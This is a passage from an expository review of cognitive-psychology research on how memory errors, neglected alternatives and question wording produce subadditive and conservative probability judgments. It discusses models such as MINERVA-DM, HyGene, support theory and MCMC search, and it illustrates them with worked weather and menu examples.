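| Rainy | 0.04 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Snowy | 0 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Sum | | | | | 1.48 | 1.00 |

The estimates sum to 1.48 even with perfect memory and no misreading, because a day can count toward several kinds of weather at once. A rainy day counts fully as rainy and partly as cloudy, snowy and sunny, for a total of 1.63 days.

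A question about wet weather leaves open whether there was snow, so one way to represent it is with a 0 in that place. The similarity of a rainy or snowy day to the question is then 5/6, and the estimate for wet weather is 0.21. The separate estimates for rain and snow sum to 0.50, which is more than the estimate for wet weather, as in the experiments.

The excess is distributed differently than under random misreading, which adds most to the rarest events, here snow. In the table, cloudy weather gains most (0.18) because it resembles both sunny and rainy weather, and snow gains least (0.07). As noted earlier, confusion between similar cases fits the family-size estimates better than uniform misreading does. It also fits the heart attack estimates, in which the physicians' estimates for the two long survival periods were the ones that added up to more than 100%. A patient who lived nine years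 is easy to confuse with one who lived eleven, but neither is much like a patient who died in the hospital.

### Lost details keep opinions near the base rate

Missing features in stored traces can also produce conservatism in the second sense, where people revise an opinion too little. In MINERVA-DM, a person estimates a conditional probability by first selecting traces similar enough to the condition, then judging the event among those traces.

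In the first section's 100 days, rain followed 16 of the 24 dark mornings and 4 of the 76 others. Suppose that three features describe a morning, including the darkness of the sky, and that the person includes a trace only if its activation is at least 0.166, the value Sprenger and colleagues use in their simulations. The trace of a bright morning matches "dark morning" on two features and differs on one, so its activation is 0.04 and the person leaves it out. If the trace has lost the sky feature, it matches on two features and differs on none, so its activation is 0.30 and the person includes it. The table assumes that traces lose no other feature.

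| Share of traces without a record of the sky | Traces selected | Rainy days among them | Estimated chance of rain given a dark morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 16 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 31.6 | 16.4 | 0.52 |
| 30% | 46.8 | 17.2 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 62 | 18 | 0.29 |
| All | 100 | 20 | 0.20 |

As more records of the sky disappear from memory, rainy and dry days look more alike to someone searching for dark mornings, so a dark sky becomes weaker evidence of rain. The estimate then moves toward the base rate of 0.20, not toward one half. This shift comes from gaps in memory rather than mistakes in reading it.

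Dougherty and colleagues list both conservatism and its opposite, base-rate neglect, among the effects their model covers. They also extend the model to experts, whose confidence can come out well or badly calibrated depending on their expertise. Costello and Watts count separate settings for how similar a trace must be, how much error occurs when memories form, how much they decay afterward, and how much detail the question contains. With that many settings, a good fit to any one result is weak evidence for the model.

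### Must an event and its negation sum to 1?

Costello and Watts object to the account of subadditivity that they attribute to Dougherty and colleagues and to a 2004 paper by Bearden and Wallsten. In that account, similar but irrelevant traces always raise an estimate, so they would raise the estimates for both an event and its negation. These would then sum to more than 1, whereas people's estimates for the two sum to about 1 on average.

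The objection holds if traces are complete. Suppose a question concerns only wet days, each either rainy or snowy. A rainy day contributes 1 to the estimate for rain and 0.30 to the estimate for snow, and a snowy day does the reverse. The two estimates sum to 1.30, whatever the mix of rain and snow.

But incomplete traces match every question less well, including the question they should match. Let a be the average activation of a trace that fits the question and b the average activation of one that doesn't. The average estimate is then

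aP + b(1 − P),

and the estimates for two complementary events sum to a + b. This is the formula for unequal error rates from earlier, with 1 − a as the rate of missing instances and b as the rate of wrongly counting non-instances. The table shows the results for six features and different values of L.

| Probability L that a feature enters memory | a | b | Sum of two complementary estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
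| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.24 | 1.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.77 |

So the model can produce binary complementarity, but only for a narrow range of L. For L = 0.9, its average estimates are almost the same as those of someone who misreads 24% of memories. The confidence interval for the sum of the Toronto students' estimates of survival and death was 0.94 to 1.04, which in this example requires L to be between about 0.87 and 0.91. The theory doesn't explain why so many subjects' memories should be exactly that good. The better form of the objection is therefore that MINERVA-DM makes binary complementarity a coincidence. The model can more easily accommodate the exceptions that some experiments have found, with sums above and below 1.

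Costello and Watts likewise argue that an account that only raises estimates cannot produce the disjunction fallacy. In the ten-day example, though, the estimate is 0.21 for wet weather and 0.33 for rain, which is a disjunction fallacy. It arises because a question that leaves a feature open cannot match any trace perfectly. Other ways of representing the question might not have this effect.

MINERVA-DM has more difficulty explaining why the balanced combinations of estimates for Irish weather averaged about 0. That result fits a constant pull on every estimate. In MINERVA-DM, the amount added to an estimate depends on what else in memory resembles the event, so there is no general reason for the additions to cancel. But a constant pull does not explain why some pairs of weather events showed more error than others, whereas differences in resemblance might.

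### Error at every stage

Hilbert (2012), in *Toward a Synthesis of Cognitive Biases*, treats memory as a noisy channel, which in information theory is anything that carries a message but sometimes garbles it. The message is the evidence a person has observed, and the output is their estimate. Hilbert argues that noise in this process can produce at least eight known biases, including conservatism and subadditivity. The noise can enter when a memory forms, while it is stored, or when the person retrieves it.

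According to Costello and Watts, Hilbert requires that the correct probability be the most likely result, that the noise be symmetrical, and that complementary probabilities be equally noisy. The last requirement, which gives binary complementarity, is an assumption, but Costello and Watts's own model also assumes that both mistakes are equally likely. Hilbert otherwise leaves the form and amount of noise open, so his theory is more general than theirs but also harder to test.

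If each stage turns a yes into a no as often as the reverse, three stages with error rates d₁, d₂ and d₃ combine as misreading and adjustment did earlier, and the overall rate D satisfies

1 − 2D = (1 − 2d₁)(1 − 2d₂)(1 − 2d₃).

Error rates of 0.04 at each of the three stages give D = 0.11, which is close to their sum. The average estimates alone are not enough to tell whether the errors happened early or late.

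The stage at which errors occur can still matter for subadditivity. If a person records a rainy day as snowy but later reads the record perfectly, the day counts once, under the wrong heading. The four estimates then sum to 1, as they did when the person sorted each day into one pile. Errors of this kind make estimates conservative but not subadditive. For the estimates to sum to more than 1, either the person must make separate errors in answering each question, or the trace must partly match several questions, as in MINERVA-DM. Recording errors should also have the same effect each time the person is asked, since the wrong record stays the same, so only errors in reading can make repeated answers vary.

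### Failing to think of the alternatives

In all of these accounts, people judge rain by looking for rainy days. A person could instead judge it by comparing the evidence for rain with the evidence for whatever else comes to mind. In the support theory of Tversky and Koehler, the judged probability of A as opposed to B is

s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)],

where s is the strength of the evidence for each. A clinician who is asked whether a patient has bronchitis might think of asthma and emphysema and weigh bronchitis against those two. If the clinician forgets emphysema, the bottom of the fraction is too small and bronchitis seems too probable. Nobody has to misremember a single patient for this to happen.

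HyGene, a model that Thomas, Dougherty and colleagues proposed in 2008, combines this comparison with the memory traces of MINERVA-DM. The patient's symptoms activate the traces of similar past patients, and a blend of those traces then cues possible diagnoses. Diagnoses come to mind one at a time, with strongly activated ones more likely to appear, until the search fails a certain number of times. Only a few fit in working memory, which holds the information a person is using. The judged probability of a diagnosis is its strength divided by the total strength of the diagnoses in working memory.

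This removes the problem with binary complementarity. If a person weighs the same two possibilities against each other whichever one the question names, the two fractions sum to 1. As in support theory, however, this result follows from the form of the comparison and needs no separate explanation in terms of memory. With many possibilities, people leave some out, and the estimates for the parts sum to more than 1.

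The two explanations of subadditivity predict inflated estimates for different parts. Suppose a customer orders one of eight dishes on each of 50 days, choosing two of them 10 times each, two 8 times, two 4 times and two 3 times. The table compares a person who misreads 27% of memories with a person who remembers every order but weighs each dish only against its most popular rival.

| Orders in 50 days | True share | Estimate with 27% misreading | Estimate with only one rival in mind |
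|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 36% | 50% |
| 8 | 16% | 34% | 44% |
| 4 | 8% | 31% | 29% |
| 3 | 6% | 30% | 23% |
| Sum for all eight dishes | 100% | 262% | 292% |

Misreading raises estimates most for the rarest dishes, while neglecting alternatives raises them most for the most popular ones. The Stanford students overestimated the common family sizes by more than recall error can explain, so neglect fits their answers better. But neglect cannot make the estimate for a specific part too low, so it does not explain why the students underestimated the share of childless couples, or why people underestimate deaths from stroke and heart disease.

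### Working memory and distraction

If people neglect alternatives because their working memory is full, those with more capacity should be less subadditive. Dougherty and Hunter found this in two 2003 papers, which Sprenger and colleagues summarize. People with a larger working memory considered more alternatives and gave lower estimates. People with more time also considered more alternatives. The alternatives people thought of were mostly the probable ones.

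People with more working memory also tend to do better on tests of mathematical ability, so the correlation could instead arise because they know that probabilities should sum to 100%. Sprenger and colleagues therefore manipulated how much attention people had to spare. Distraction should make alternatives harder to keep in mind without removing someone's knowledge of probability.

In their first experiment, 167 people from the University of Maryland community imagined waiting tables at a diner. They watched four regular customers order on 50 consecutive days, each from a separate menu of eight dishes. The table above shows the order frequencies. Later they judged how likely each customer was to order each dish. Before each judgment they saw 1, 4, 6 or 8 letters, which they had to repeat afterward.

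| Letters to remember | Letters recalled | Sum of the eight estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 261.8% |
| 4 | 96% | 265.4% |
| 6 | 84% | 264.7% |
| 8 | 67% | 271.5% |

The letters had a small effect, which was statistically reliable after the researchers controlled for differences in people's working memory. Eight letters added only 10 points to a total that was already more than 160 points too high. Either people neglect most of the alternatives even when they have almost nothing else to remember, or something other than limited attention produces most of the excess. Working memory capacity was also only modestly correlated with the totals (−0.19 to −0.28).

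Sprenger and colleagues suspected that remembering letters was not distracting enough. In the second experiment, 73 students pressed keys in response to tones while making their judgments. The tones came either in a fixed order, which required little attention, or in a random order. The average total was 177% with the fixed order and 192% with the random order. These totals covered only six dishes this time, because the researchers left out the two they had used as cues.

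Random recall error could also explain this if distraction raises d, the rate of misreading, because totals should then rise. The totals in the first experiment require d to go from 0.27 to 0.29. More misreading should also make it harder to tell popular dishes from unpopular ones, but such a small increase would hardly change how well people ranked them. So although the letters had no reliable effect on the ranking, this test can't separate the explanations.

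Research on memory itself provides better evidence. Craik and colleagues found in 1996 that distraction harms learning a lot but recall only a little. If that is right, distraction during judgment probably affects the comparison of alternatives more than the recall of memories. Others have found that distraction does interfere with recall, and Sprenger and colleagues accept that their experiments cannot settle whether it affected recall or comparison.

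The third experiment moved the distraction to the learning stage. While watching the orders, one group of the 101 students pressed keys in response to random tones and the other in response to predictable tones. Everyone then recalled dishes from two of the four menus and judged probabilities without distraction. The students who had learned with the random tones recalled fewer dishes, and their probability judgments had higher totals. Across all students, those who recalled more dishes had lower totals, with correlations of −0.47 for menus with fairly even frequencies and −0.33 for menus with a few dominant dishes. When the researchers controlled for the number of dishes recalled, the effect of distraction on totals disappeared.

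Sprenger and colleagues read this as evidence that people who recall fewer alternatives give higher estimates. The result fits that explanation, but the number of dishes a person can recall also reflects how well they remember the menu overall. The distracted students also named more dishes that did not belong, an average of 0.69 compared with 0.24 in the other group. Someone who learned the menu badly would probably both forget alternatives and misread memories, and controlling for the number recalled would remove much of the effect whichever of the two caused it. The result was also the opposite of what HyGene had predicted. In the researchers' simulations, better storage strengthened the dish in question more than it strengthened its rivals, so totals rose.

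Varying the frequencies would separate the two explanations more cleanly. With a fixed rate of misreading, the total depends only on the number of dishes. If people compare each dish with its two strongest rivals, a menu with frequencies of 10, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1 should give a total of about 190%. One with frequencies of 15, 10, 7, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 should give only about 119%, because two rivals account for most of the total frequency. Sprenger and colleagues cite earlier work by Dougherty and Hunter in which estimates depended on the strength of the alternatives. This is evidence for the comparison explanation, because a single error rate does not predict it.

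The apparent strength of the link with memory may also depend on how researchers measure memory. *Grounding Judgment Phenomena in Memory*, a University of Maryland thesis, found that people's general ability to retrieve things from long-term memory may limit their likelihood judgments, but the type of relation changed with the memory model used to measure that ability.

### Events from one's own life

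The alternatives matter less when people estimate how often something happened. The number of times a person went to the dentist last year does not depend on how often they saw other doctors, so they have no reason to weigh one against the other. Yet Mulford and Dawes (1999), in *Subadditivity in Memory for Personal Events*, found that people's estimates of how often events occurred in their own lives can also be subadditive, and neglected alternatives are unlikely to be the cause.

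They found subadditivity even when the parts they asked about covered only some of the wider event. Random recall error can produce this. In the earlier example of 100 winter days with d = 0.1, the average estimates for cloudy and rainy days are 0.34 and 0.26, which add up to 0.60. The average estimate for all days that were not sunny is only 0.58, even though those days also include the snowy ones.

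Forgetting can also make estimates subadditive, but only if people forget more instances when asked broad questions than when asked narrow ones. For example, someone asked about medical appointments may not think of dentist visits until a question mentions the dentist. Failing to think of instances is different from misreading them or failing to think of rivals. Mulford and Dawes point out that people can therefore give very different reports about the same period of their lives, depending on how finely a researcher divides the events.

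### Memories that get in the way

Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2021), in *Memory and Probability*, explain why broad questions might have this effect. In their model, a hypothesis is a cue that makes similar experiences easier to recall. The person makes the same number of attempts at recall for each hypothesis, counts the successes and compares the counts. Other experiences compete for recall, so someone who thinks of deaths from floods may instead remember a death from accidental drowning, or people who survived a flood. Each of these uses up an attempt without adding to the count.

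Hypotheses with varied instances suffer most. Snowy days are much alike, so "snow" is a good cue for them. "Any weather other than snow" covers sunny, cloudy and rainy days that have little in common, so it is a poor cue for each of them. Suppose that two days of the same kind have a similarity of 1 and two days of different kinds a similarity of 0.2. For the 100 winter days, 10 of them snowy, an attempt to recall snow succeeds with probability

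10 × 1 / (10 × 1 + 90 × 0.2) ≈ 0.36.

An attempt to recall other weather succeeds with probability 0.96. Without the influence of similarity, the probabilities would be 0.10 for snow and 0.90 for other weather. After many attempts, the estimate for snow is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.96), or about 0.27, although the true share is 0.10. The same calculation gives 0.38 for rain, 0.44 for dry cloud and 0.49 for sun, so the four estimates sum to 1.58. The estimates for each event and its negation still sum to 1, because the person compares the two counts. The model thus produces both patterns without any misreading, although they depend partly on the comparison.

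Bordalo and colleagues' model also differs from MINERVA-DM in how similar but irrelevant memories affect estimates. In MINERVA-DM, remembered drownings make flood deaths seem more common because they partly count as flood deaths, whereas in Bordalo and colleagues' model they make flood deaths seem less common because they interfere with recalling flood deaths.

To test their predictions, Bordalo and colleagues showed people 40 images that differed in content and sometimes in color, then asked how likely a randomly chosen image was to have some property. They varied the images and the cues in the question, and also measured recall. By changing the amount of interference, they could make people overestimate or underestimate unlikely events. Recall and probability estimates were strongly correlated across all versions of the experiment. News and personal experience can't explain the errors,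 because the images were the only relevant experience.

These results are hard to explain with a single fixed rate of misreading, which raises the average estimate for every rare event, whatever the event resembles. The Bayesian sampler has the same problem if people recall instances without regard to similarity.

People in the experiments also revised their opinions too much in some cases and too little in others. The model predicts that people will overreact to evidence that points to an unlikely hypothesis and underreact when the hypothesis is already very likely. In between, they should overreact to informative evidence and underreact to weak evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found the opposite of this last prediction, with people inferring too much from weak signals and too little from strong ones. The tasks may explain part of the difference, since people who have to recall which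 images they saw face interference that people who know the contents of two bags do not.

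## Why does naming examples inside one question sometimes raise and sometimes lower the estimate?

"A tax, corporate, patent or other type of lawyer" describes the same people as "a lawyer." Naming examples within one question like this is called implicit unpacking. People give a single estimate for either wording, so there are no parts to add up. Yet Zhu and colleagues, who use this example, note that naming examples can raise or lower the estimate.

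If the rate of recall error is fixed, the average estimate should be the same for both wordings, because it depends only on that rate and on the proportion of remembered people who are lawyers. The Bayesian sampler's adjustment for a small sample also gives the same average for both.

Two variations on the recall-error model predict that naming examples changes the estimate. In one, people check memory separately for each type of lawyer on the list, which raises the estimate. In the other, the error rate is higher for events joined by "or", which moves the estimate closer to one half. But neither effect depends on which examples the question names, and in experiments the choice of examples matters a great deal.

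### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler developed support theory to explain how wording affects probability judgments. In the theory, the judged probability of A rather than B is s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)], where the support s is the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind. If support were the number of matching cases and every description brought all of them to mind, the formula would give the proportion of A cases among all A and B cases. The theory departs from probability theory because a general description may bring to mind only some of what it covers.

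Suppose the evidence in a criminal trial gives a guilty verdict a support of 6, a not guilty verdict 3 and a hung jury (jurors who cannot agree) 1. A person who is asked how likely the trial is to end without a guilty verdict may think only of a not guilty verdict and answer 3/(3 + 6), or 0.33. A person who is asked about "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" considers both and answers 4/(4 + 6), or 0.40.

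Rottenstreich and Tversky compared these two wordings in 1997 and found a higher median estimate for the one that mentioned a hung jury. When the alternative was accidental death, people also gave a higher probability to "death from homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" than to "death from homicide".

For an event H with parts H₁ and H₂, the 1997 version of the theory assumes

s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂).

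The first inequality accounts for the effect of listing parts within a question. The second allows separate estimates of the parts to add up to more than the single estimate given when the parts are listed together. The 1994 version treated these two quantities as equal.

In the same trial, estimates for three outcomes can sum to more than 1, while estimates for two sum to exactly 1. Suppose that "any other outcome" brings to mind only the strongest alternative. The estimates would be 6/9 for a guilty verdict, 3/9 for a not guilty verdict and 1/7 for a hung jury, which sum to 1.14. With all the alternatives in mind, they would instead be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With only two descriptions, there is no alternative to overlook, so the estimates sum to 1.

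Listing the alternatives to an event should lower its estimate. If the question about a guilty verdict mentions both other outcomes, the estimate falls from 0.67 to 0.60. The abstract of *Support Theory* reports experimental evidence that estimates rise when a question unpacks the event and fall when it unpacks the alternative.

Karmarkar (2022) cites later studies in which listing the ways a product failure, trial verdict or other event could happen made people think it more likely. But the effect of listing parts within one question is not very reliable. Rottenstreich and Tversky predicted it for three problems and found it in two.

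### Horses and tarantulas

In 1999 Hadjichristidis and colleagues found that naming examples can also lower the estimate. Students gave a lower probability to "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" than to "death from a natural cause." This contradicts support theory, under which reminding people of asthma should add support or leave it unchanged.

Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, tested whether the choice of examples determines if naming them raises or lowers the estimate. They gave 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States eight short problems. One concerned Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely Sarah was to hate some types of pets, as opposed to loving all pets. Others judged whether Sarah "hates tarantulas or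 some other types of pets," and a third group got horses instead of tarantulas. Two more groups answered the plain question after memorizing, for a minute, a list of words that included the example.

| Wording of the question | Typical example (tarantulas) | Untypical example (horses) |
|---|---|---|
| Question names the example | 57.3 | 44.6 |
| Plain question, after memorizing the example | 55.1 | 55.0 |
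| Plain question only | 56.2 | 56.2 |

These are average estimates, on a scale from 0 to 100, over the seven problems the researchers kept. Naming a typical example barely changed the estimate, while naming an untypical one lowered it by about 12 points.

An example affected the estimate only when it was part of the question. Students in the memorizing groups who had just studied the word "horses" presumably had it readily in mind, but their estimates did not fall.

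The phrase "as opposed to loving all pets" specifies the alternative, which makes it less likely that the students misread "horses or some other types of pets" as meaning large farm animals.

Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found the same pattern, in which naming typical examples did not change estimates and naming untypical ones lowered them. In one question, people judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease." Sloman and colleagues argue that people interpret a category narrowly. When asked about disease, people already think of typical diseases, so naming one changes nothing. When the question names cirrhosis, they think of cirrhosis instead of cancer or heart disease, despite the phrase "any other disease."

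On this account, an untypical example lowers the estimate only if there is less evidence for it than for the cases it displaces. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai report in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment* that Sloman and colleagues also confirmed the reverse prediction, that untypical examples with strong evidence raise the estimate.

The kind of list may partly explain why these results differ from those of 1997. The 1997 lists were complete. A trial that does not end in a guilty verdict must end in a not guilty verdict or a hung jury, and every murderer is either an acquaintance of the victim or a stranger. A complete list can remind people of a possibility they had overlooked, and there are no unlisted possibilities for it to displace from their thoughts. The lists that lowered estimates named a few examples and covered the rest with a phrase like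 "or some other."

### Changing how support adds up

Hadjichristidis and colleagues thought small changes to support theory could account for their results. Support could be negative, named examples could replace the ones people would otherwise have thought of, or people could average the support for the cases they consider instead of adding it.

Suppose, using numbers chosen to resemble the students' answers, that the pets Sarah might hate have a support of 6 in the plain question and "loves all pets" has a support of 5. The estimate is then 6/11, or 0.55. Hating horses has a support of only 2. If people add that 2 to the 6 when the question names horses, the estimate rises to 8/13, or 0.62. If they average the 6 and the 2 to get 4, it falls to 4/9, or 0.44.

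A 1999 study by Rottenstreich, Brenner and Sood supports averaging for some questions. After reading a description of Linda much like the one in the conjunction fallacy problem, people judged "Linda is a journalist" more likely than "Linda is a journalist or a realtor." Adding a possibility can lower an average but never a sum. The effect disappeared when the question was about a randomly selected American instead of a described person.

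Averaging makes the wrong prediction for the trial, however, because under averaging, naming a hung jury with a support of 1 alongside an acquittal with a support of 3 would lower the estimate. Hadjichristidis and colleagues therefore suggest that people average when they judge by similarity to a description and add when they judge by frequencies or reasons. This fits the known results, but researchers can test it only if they can tell beforehand which way people will judge a question.

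Listing alternatives doesn't always have the effect support theory predicts. Leblanc (1996) suggested alternatives to people making diagnoses, and their belief in the main diagnosis did not fall. A second experiment confirmed that the alternatives had to be plausible to lower it. If the main diagnosis was much stronger than the alternatives, mentioning them raised belief in it.

The rule that two complementary estimates sum to 1 also has exceptions. In Macchi, Osherson and Krantz's *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, some people judged the probability that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than gasoline, and others judged the reverse. The average answers summed to less than 1. Perhaps people who know little about either liquid find little evidence for whichever statement they are asked about. Support theory in its usual form cannot account for this, because it calculates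 both judgments from the same two amounts of support, so they must sum to 1.

Counting remembered instances doesn't explain a sum below 1 well either. Recall errors would produce such a sum if people missed instances more often than they wrongly added them, but few people have memories of comparing the freezing points of alcohol and gasoline.

### A search that starts at the named example

Support theory does not specify how a description brings evidence to mind. Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017), in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, propose a mechanism borrowed from statistics, where it is called Markov chain Monte Carlo. The person doesn't draw cases independently but moves from one to the next:

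1. The search starts at the example named in the question. If there are several, a separate search starts from each, and they share the available time. If there are none, the starting case is random, and common cases are more likely to be chosen.
2. A new case comes to mind, often one similar to the current case.
3. If the new case is more probable than the current one, the person moves to it. If it is less probable, they move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, so a case half as probable gets a move half the time.
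4. If they do not move, they count the current case again.
5. After a limited number of steps, the estimate is the share of counted cases that fit the event.

A person only needs to compare two cases at a time, without knowing the probability of either. After enough steps the share approaches the true probability, wherever the search began. People stop early because thinking takes time and effort, so the starting point still affects the answer.

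Suppose that out of every 100 days, a mountain town has 50 that are snowy, 5 sleety, 25 sunny, and 20 cloudy but dry, so the probability of wet weather is 0.55. For simplicity, suppose also that whichever kind of day a person is thinking of, the other three are equally likely to come to mind next. A person thinking of a snowy day moves to a sleety day only a tenth of the times one comes to mind, and stays at snow on two thirds of the steps from there. A person thinking of a sleety day always moves, and two times out of three they move to a dry day.

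| Question | Where the search starts | Average estimate after 5 cases | After 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Snow or other wet weather" | Snowy day | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| "Wet weather" | Random wet day, usually snowy | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| "Sleet or other wet weather" | Sleety day | 0.58 | 0.55 |

Naming snow changes almost nothing, because the plain question usually starts the search there anyway, and naming sleet lowers the estimate. Sloman and colleagues found this pattern. If the event had many rare kinds, the plain question would start the search at a rare one more often, and naming a typical example would then raise the estimate.

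Simple anchoring, in which people start from a number and adjust it too little, cannot explain why examples sometimes raise the estimate and sometimes lower it. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that starting from the low probability of sleet could explain an estimate that is too low. But snow is also less probable than wet weather as a whole, so adjusting upward from the probability of snow should never produce an estimate above the one for the plain question.

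The search may also explain Leblanc's result. In 2004 Windschitl and Chambers found that people judged an event more probable when the question mentioned implausible alternatives to it. If the search starts at an implausible alternative, the person soon leaves it and may move to a case that fits the event, so the alternatives get a smaller share of the count.

### Chairs, curtains, cows and canoes

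Dasgupta and colleagues tested their explanation with questions about scenes. A participant imagines that a friend, looking at a scene, names one object in it, such as a table. The participant judges the probability that the scene also contains an object whose name starts with C. The question either gives no examples, or begins with typical ones ("a chair, a computer, a curtain") or untypical ones ("a cannon, a cow, a canoe") followed by "or any other object starting with a C." The category is the same in all three versions, and its boundaries are much clearer than those of "pets."

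In the first experiment, 59 people answered nine such questions with 20 seconds for each. Typical examples raised their estimates and untypical ones lowered them. Both differences were more than four times their standard errors.

The second experiment, with 180 people, paired the same examples with different objects. A cabin and a crosswalk are typical of a scene with a road and untypical of one with a sink, and the reverse is true of a cup and a coffee maker. Untypical examples lowered the estimates for both sets of scenes, so the effect depends on how well an example fits the scene, not just on how common the object is. But typical examples did not raise the estimates for either set.

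The lowering effect is more consistent than the raising effect of typical examples. Lowering occurred in both of these experiments, in two more by Dasgupta and colleagues, and in the earlier work on pets and diseases. According to Dasgupta and colleagues, Sloman and colleagues found the raising effect only because of one item, in which "staple gun" probably widened people's idea of guns sold in a hardware store.

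Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that their time limit may have revealed the raising effect, because people with more time to think can search until their starting point no longer matters. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the effect did not appear in the second experiment, which used the same procedure as the first.

They tested the role of time more directly by repeating the first experiment with a five-second limit, and then with three digits to remember during each judgment. Both effects should grow if people take fewer steps, but the results were mixed.

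| Change | People | Raising effect of typical examples | Lowering effect of untypical examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five seconds to answer | 62 | Larger for faster answers | No reliable difference between faster and slower answers |
| Three digits to remember | 69 | No reliable change from the first experiment | Larger than in the first experiment |

A search of 230 steps best fitted people's estimates in the first two experiments together, compared with 170 steps under time pressure and 110 when people also had to remember digits. This is the predicted order, but the researchers also let the number of hidden objects in the imagined scene vary, and it fell from 6 to 3 to 2, so it is unclear how much of the change comes from shorter searches. The step counts are not comparable with the three to seven independent draws that Sundh and colleagues estimated, because a search counts the same case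 many times.

### What the search can replace

The search also makes the estimates for separately judged parts sum to more than 1, which might seem to make recall error unnecessary. If each of the four questions about the mountain town starts the search at the kind of weather it names, the average estimates after five cases are 0.65 for snow, 0.23 for sleet, 0.42 for sun and 0.38 for dry cloud. These sum to 1.68 without any recall error.

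The difficulty is binary complementarity, under which the estimates for wet and dry weather should sum to about 1. In the table above, the plain question about wet weather starts at a wet day and gets an average estimate of 0.68. By the same rule, a question about dry weather starts at a dry day and gets 0.60, so the two sum to 1.28.

Dasgupta and colleagues avoid this by assuming that people use one search for an event and its negation and sort the cases they visit into two groups. The two estimates then sum to 1 if the search starts in the same place for both questions. But if the search for the plain question about wet weather can start at any kind of day, the average estimate is exactly 0.55, and naming sleet raises it to 0.58 instead of lowering it.

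This reversal need not occur when there are more possibilities. Someone who starts from a cow in a scene with a table may think of fields and barns for a long time before thinking of a chair. In the researchers' simulations of scenes and diseases, which involve many more possibilities, untypical examples lower the estimates. So the search can both lower estimates and produce binary complementarity, but only under particular assumptions about where it starts and how many other cases there are. Equal rates of misreading produce binary complementarity without such assumptions.

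The two mechanisms therefore more plausibly work together. The wording influences which cases come to mind, and people then misread some of them or adjust the count. If the proportion among the cases that come to mind is 0.68 for the plain question and 0.58 when the question names sleet, a person who misreads one case in ten will give average estimates of 0.64 and 0.56. Recall error reduces the effect of the wording from 0.10 to 0.08 in this example.

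Misreading remembered instances can explain why estimates are pulled toward one half and why estimates for separately judged parts add up to too much, since neither effect depends on which examples a question names. It can't by itself explain why naming examples sometimes lowers an estimate, because that effect depends on which examples are named. One possible explanation is that people search memory from a starting point set by the question's wording. The autocorrelated successor to the Bayesian sampler also moves between neighboring cases, so it could combine the search and the adjustment in one model.

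There is little direct evidence, though, that wording affects estimates by changing what people retrieve. In the experiment about Sarah's pets, memorizing "horses" did not lower the estimates, so anyone proposing a search model has to explain why people start their search from an example in the question but not from a word they studied a minute earlier.

Experiments on the diversity of examples are a closer test. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai asked how probable it was that an Italian businessman would travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city." Other participants saw Marseilles and Helsinki in place of Budapest and Prague. The examples in the two lists were about equally typical and equally probable. Over 12 questions of this kind, 131 people's estimates averaged about 54% with diverse examples and 49% with similar ones.

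Participants might have taken the first list to mean only eastern European cities. To check, the researchers asked another 102 people which cases belonged to each category. Similar examples led people to read the category more narrowly in three of the 12 questions, but the effect of diversity was no smaller in the other nine.

They then tested whether diverse examples bring a wider range of cases to mind. After judging a probability, 494 people listed as many members of the category as they could in 45 seconds. Those who had seen diverse examples named about as many members as the others (5.4 against 5.2), from slightly more subcategories (3.0 against 2.8). But neither count accounted for the difference in estimates. The lists may be a poor record of what came to mind during the judgment, since people wrote them afterward.

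The effect even appeared in a lottery. Participants imagined that someone had bought every ticket numbered above 50 out of 100, which made the chance of winning exactly one half. They rated the chance of winning with "#57, #74, #89 or any other of their lottery tickets" at 3.98 on a six-point scale, and with "#70, #72, #74 or any other" at 3.68. The difference is small but, with 297 participants, unlikely to be due to chance. Forgotten or misread memories cannot be the cause, because the question contains everything needed to answer it. The researchers suggest that people may judge a list as more probable when it seems to represent the whole category better.
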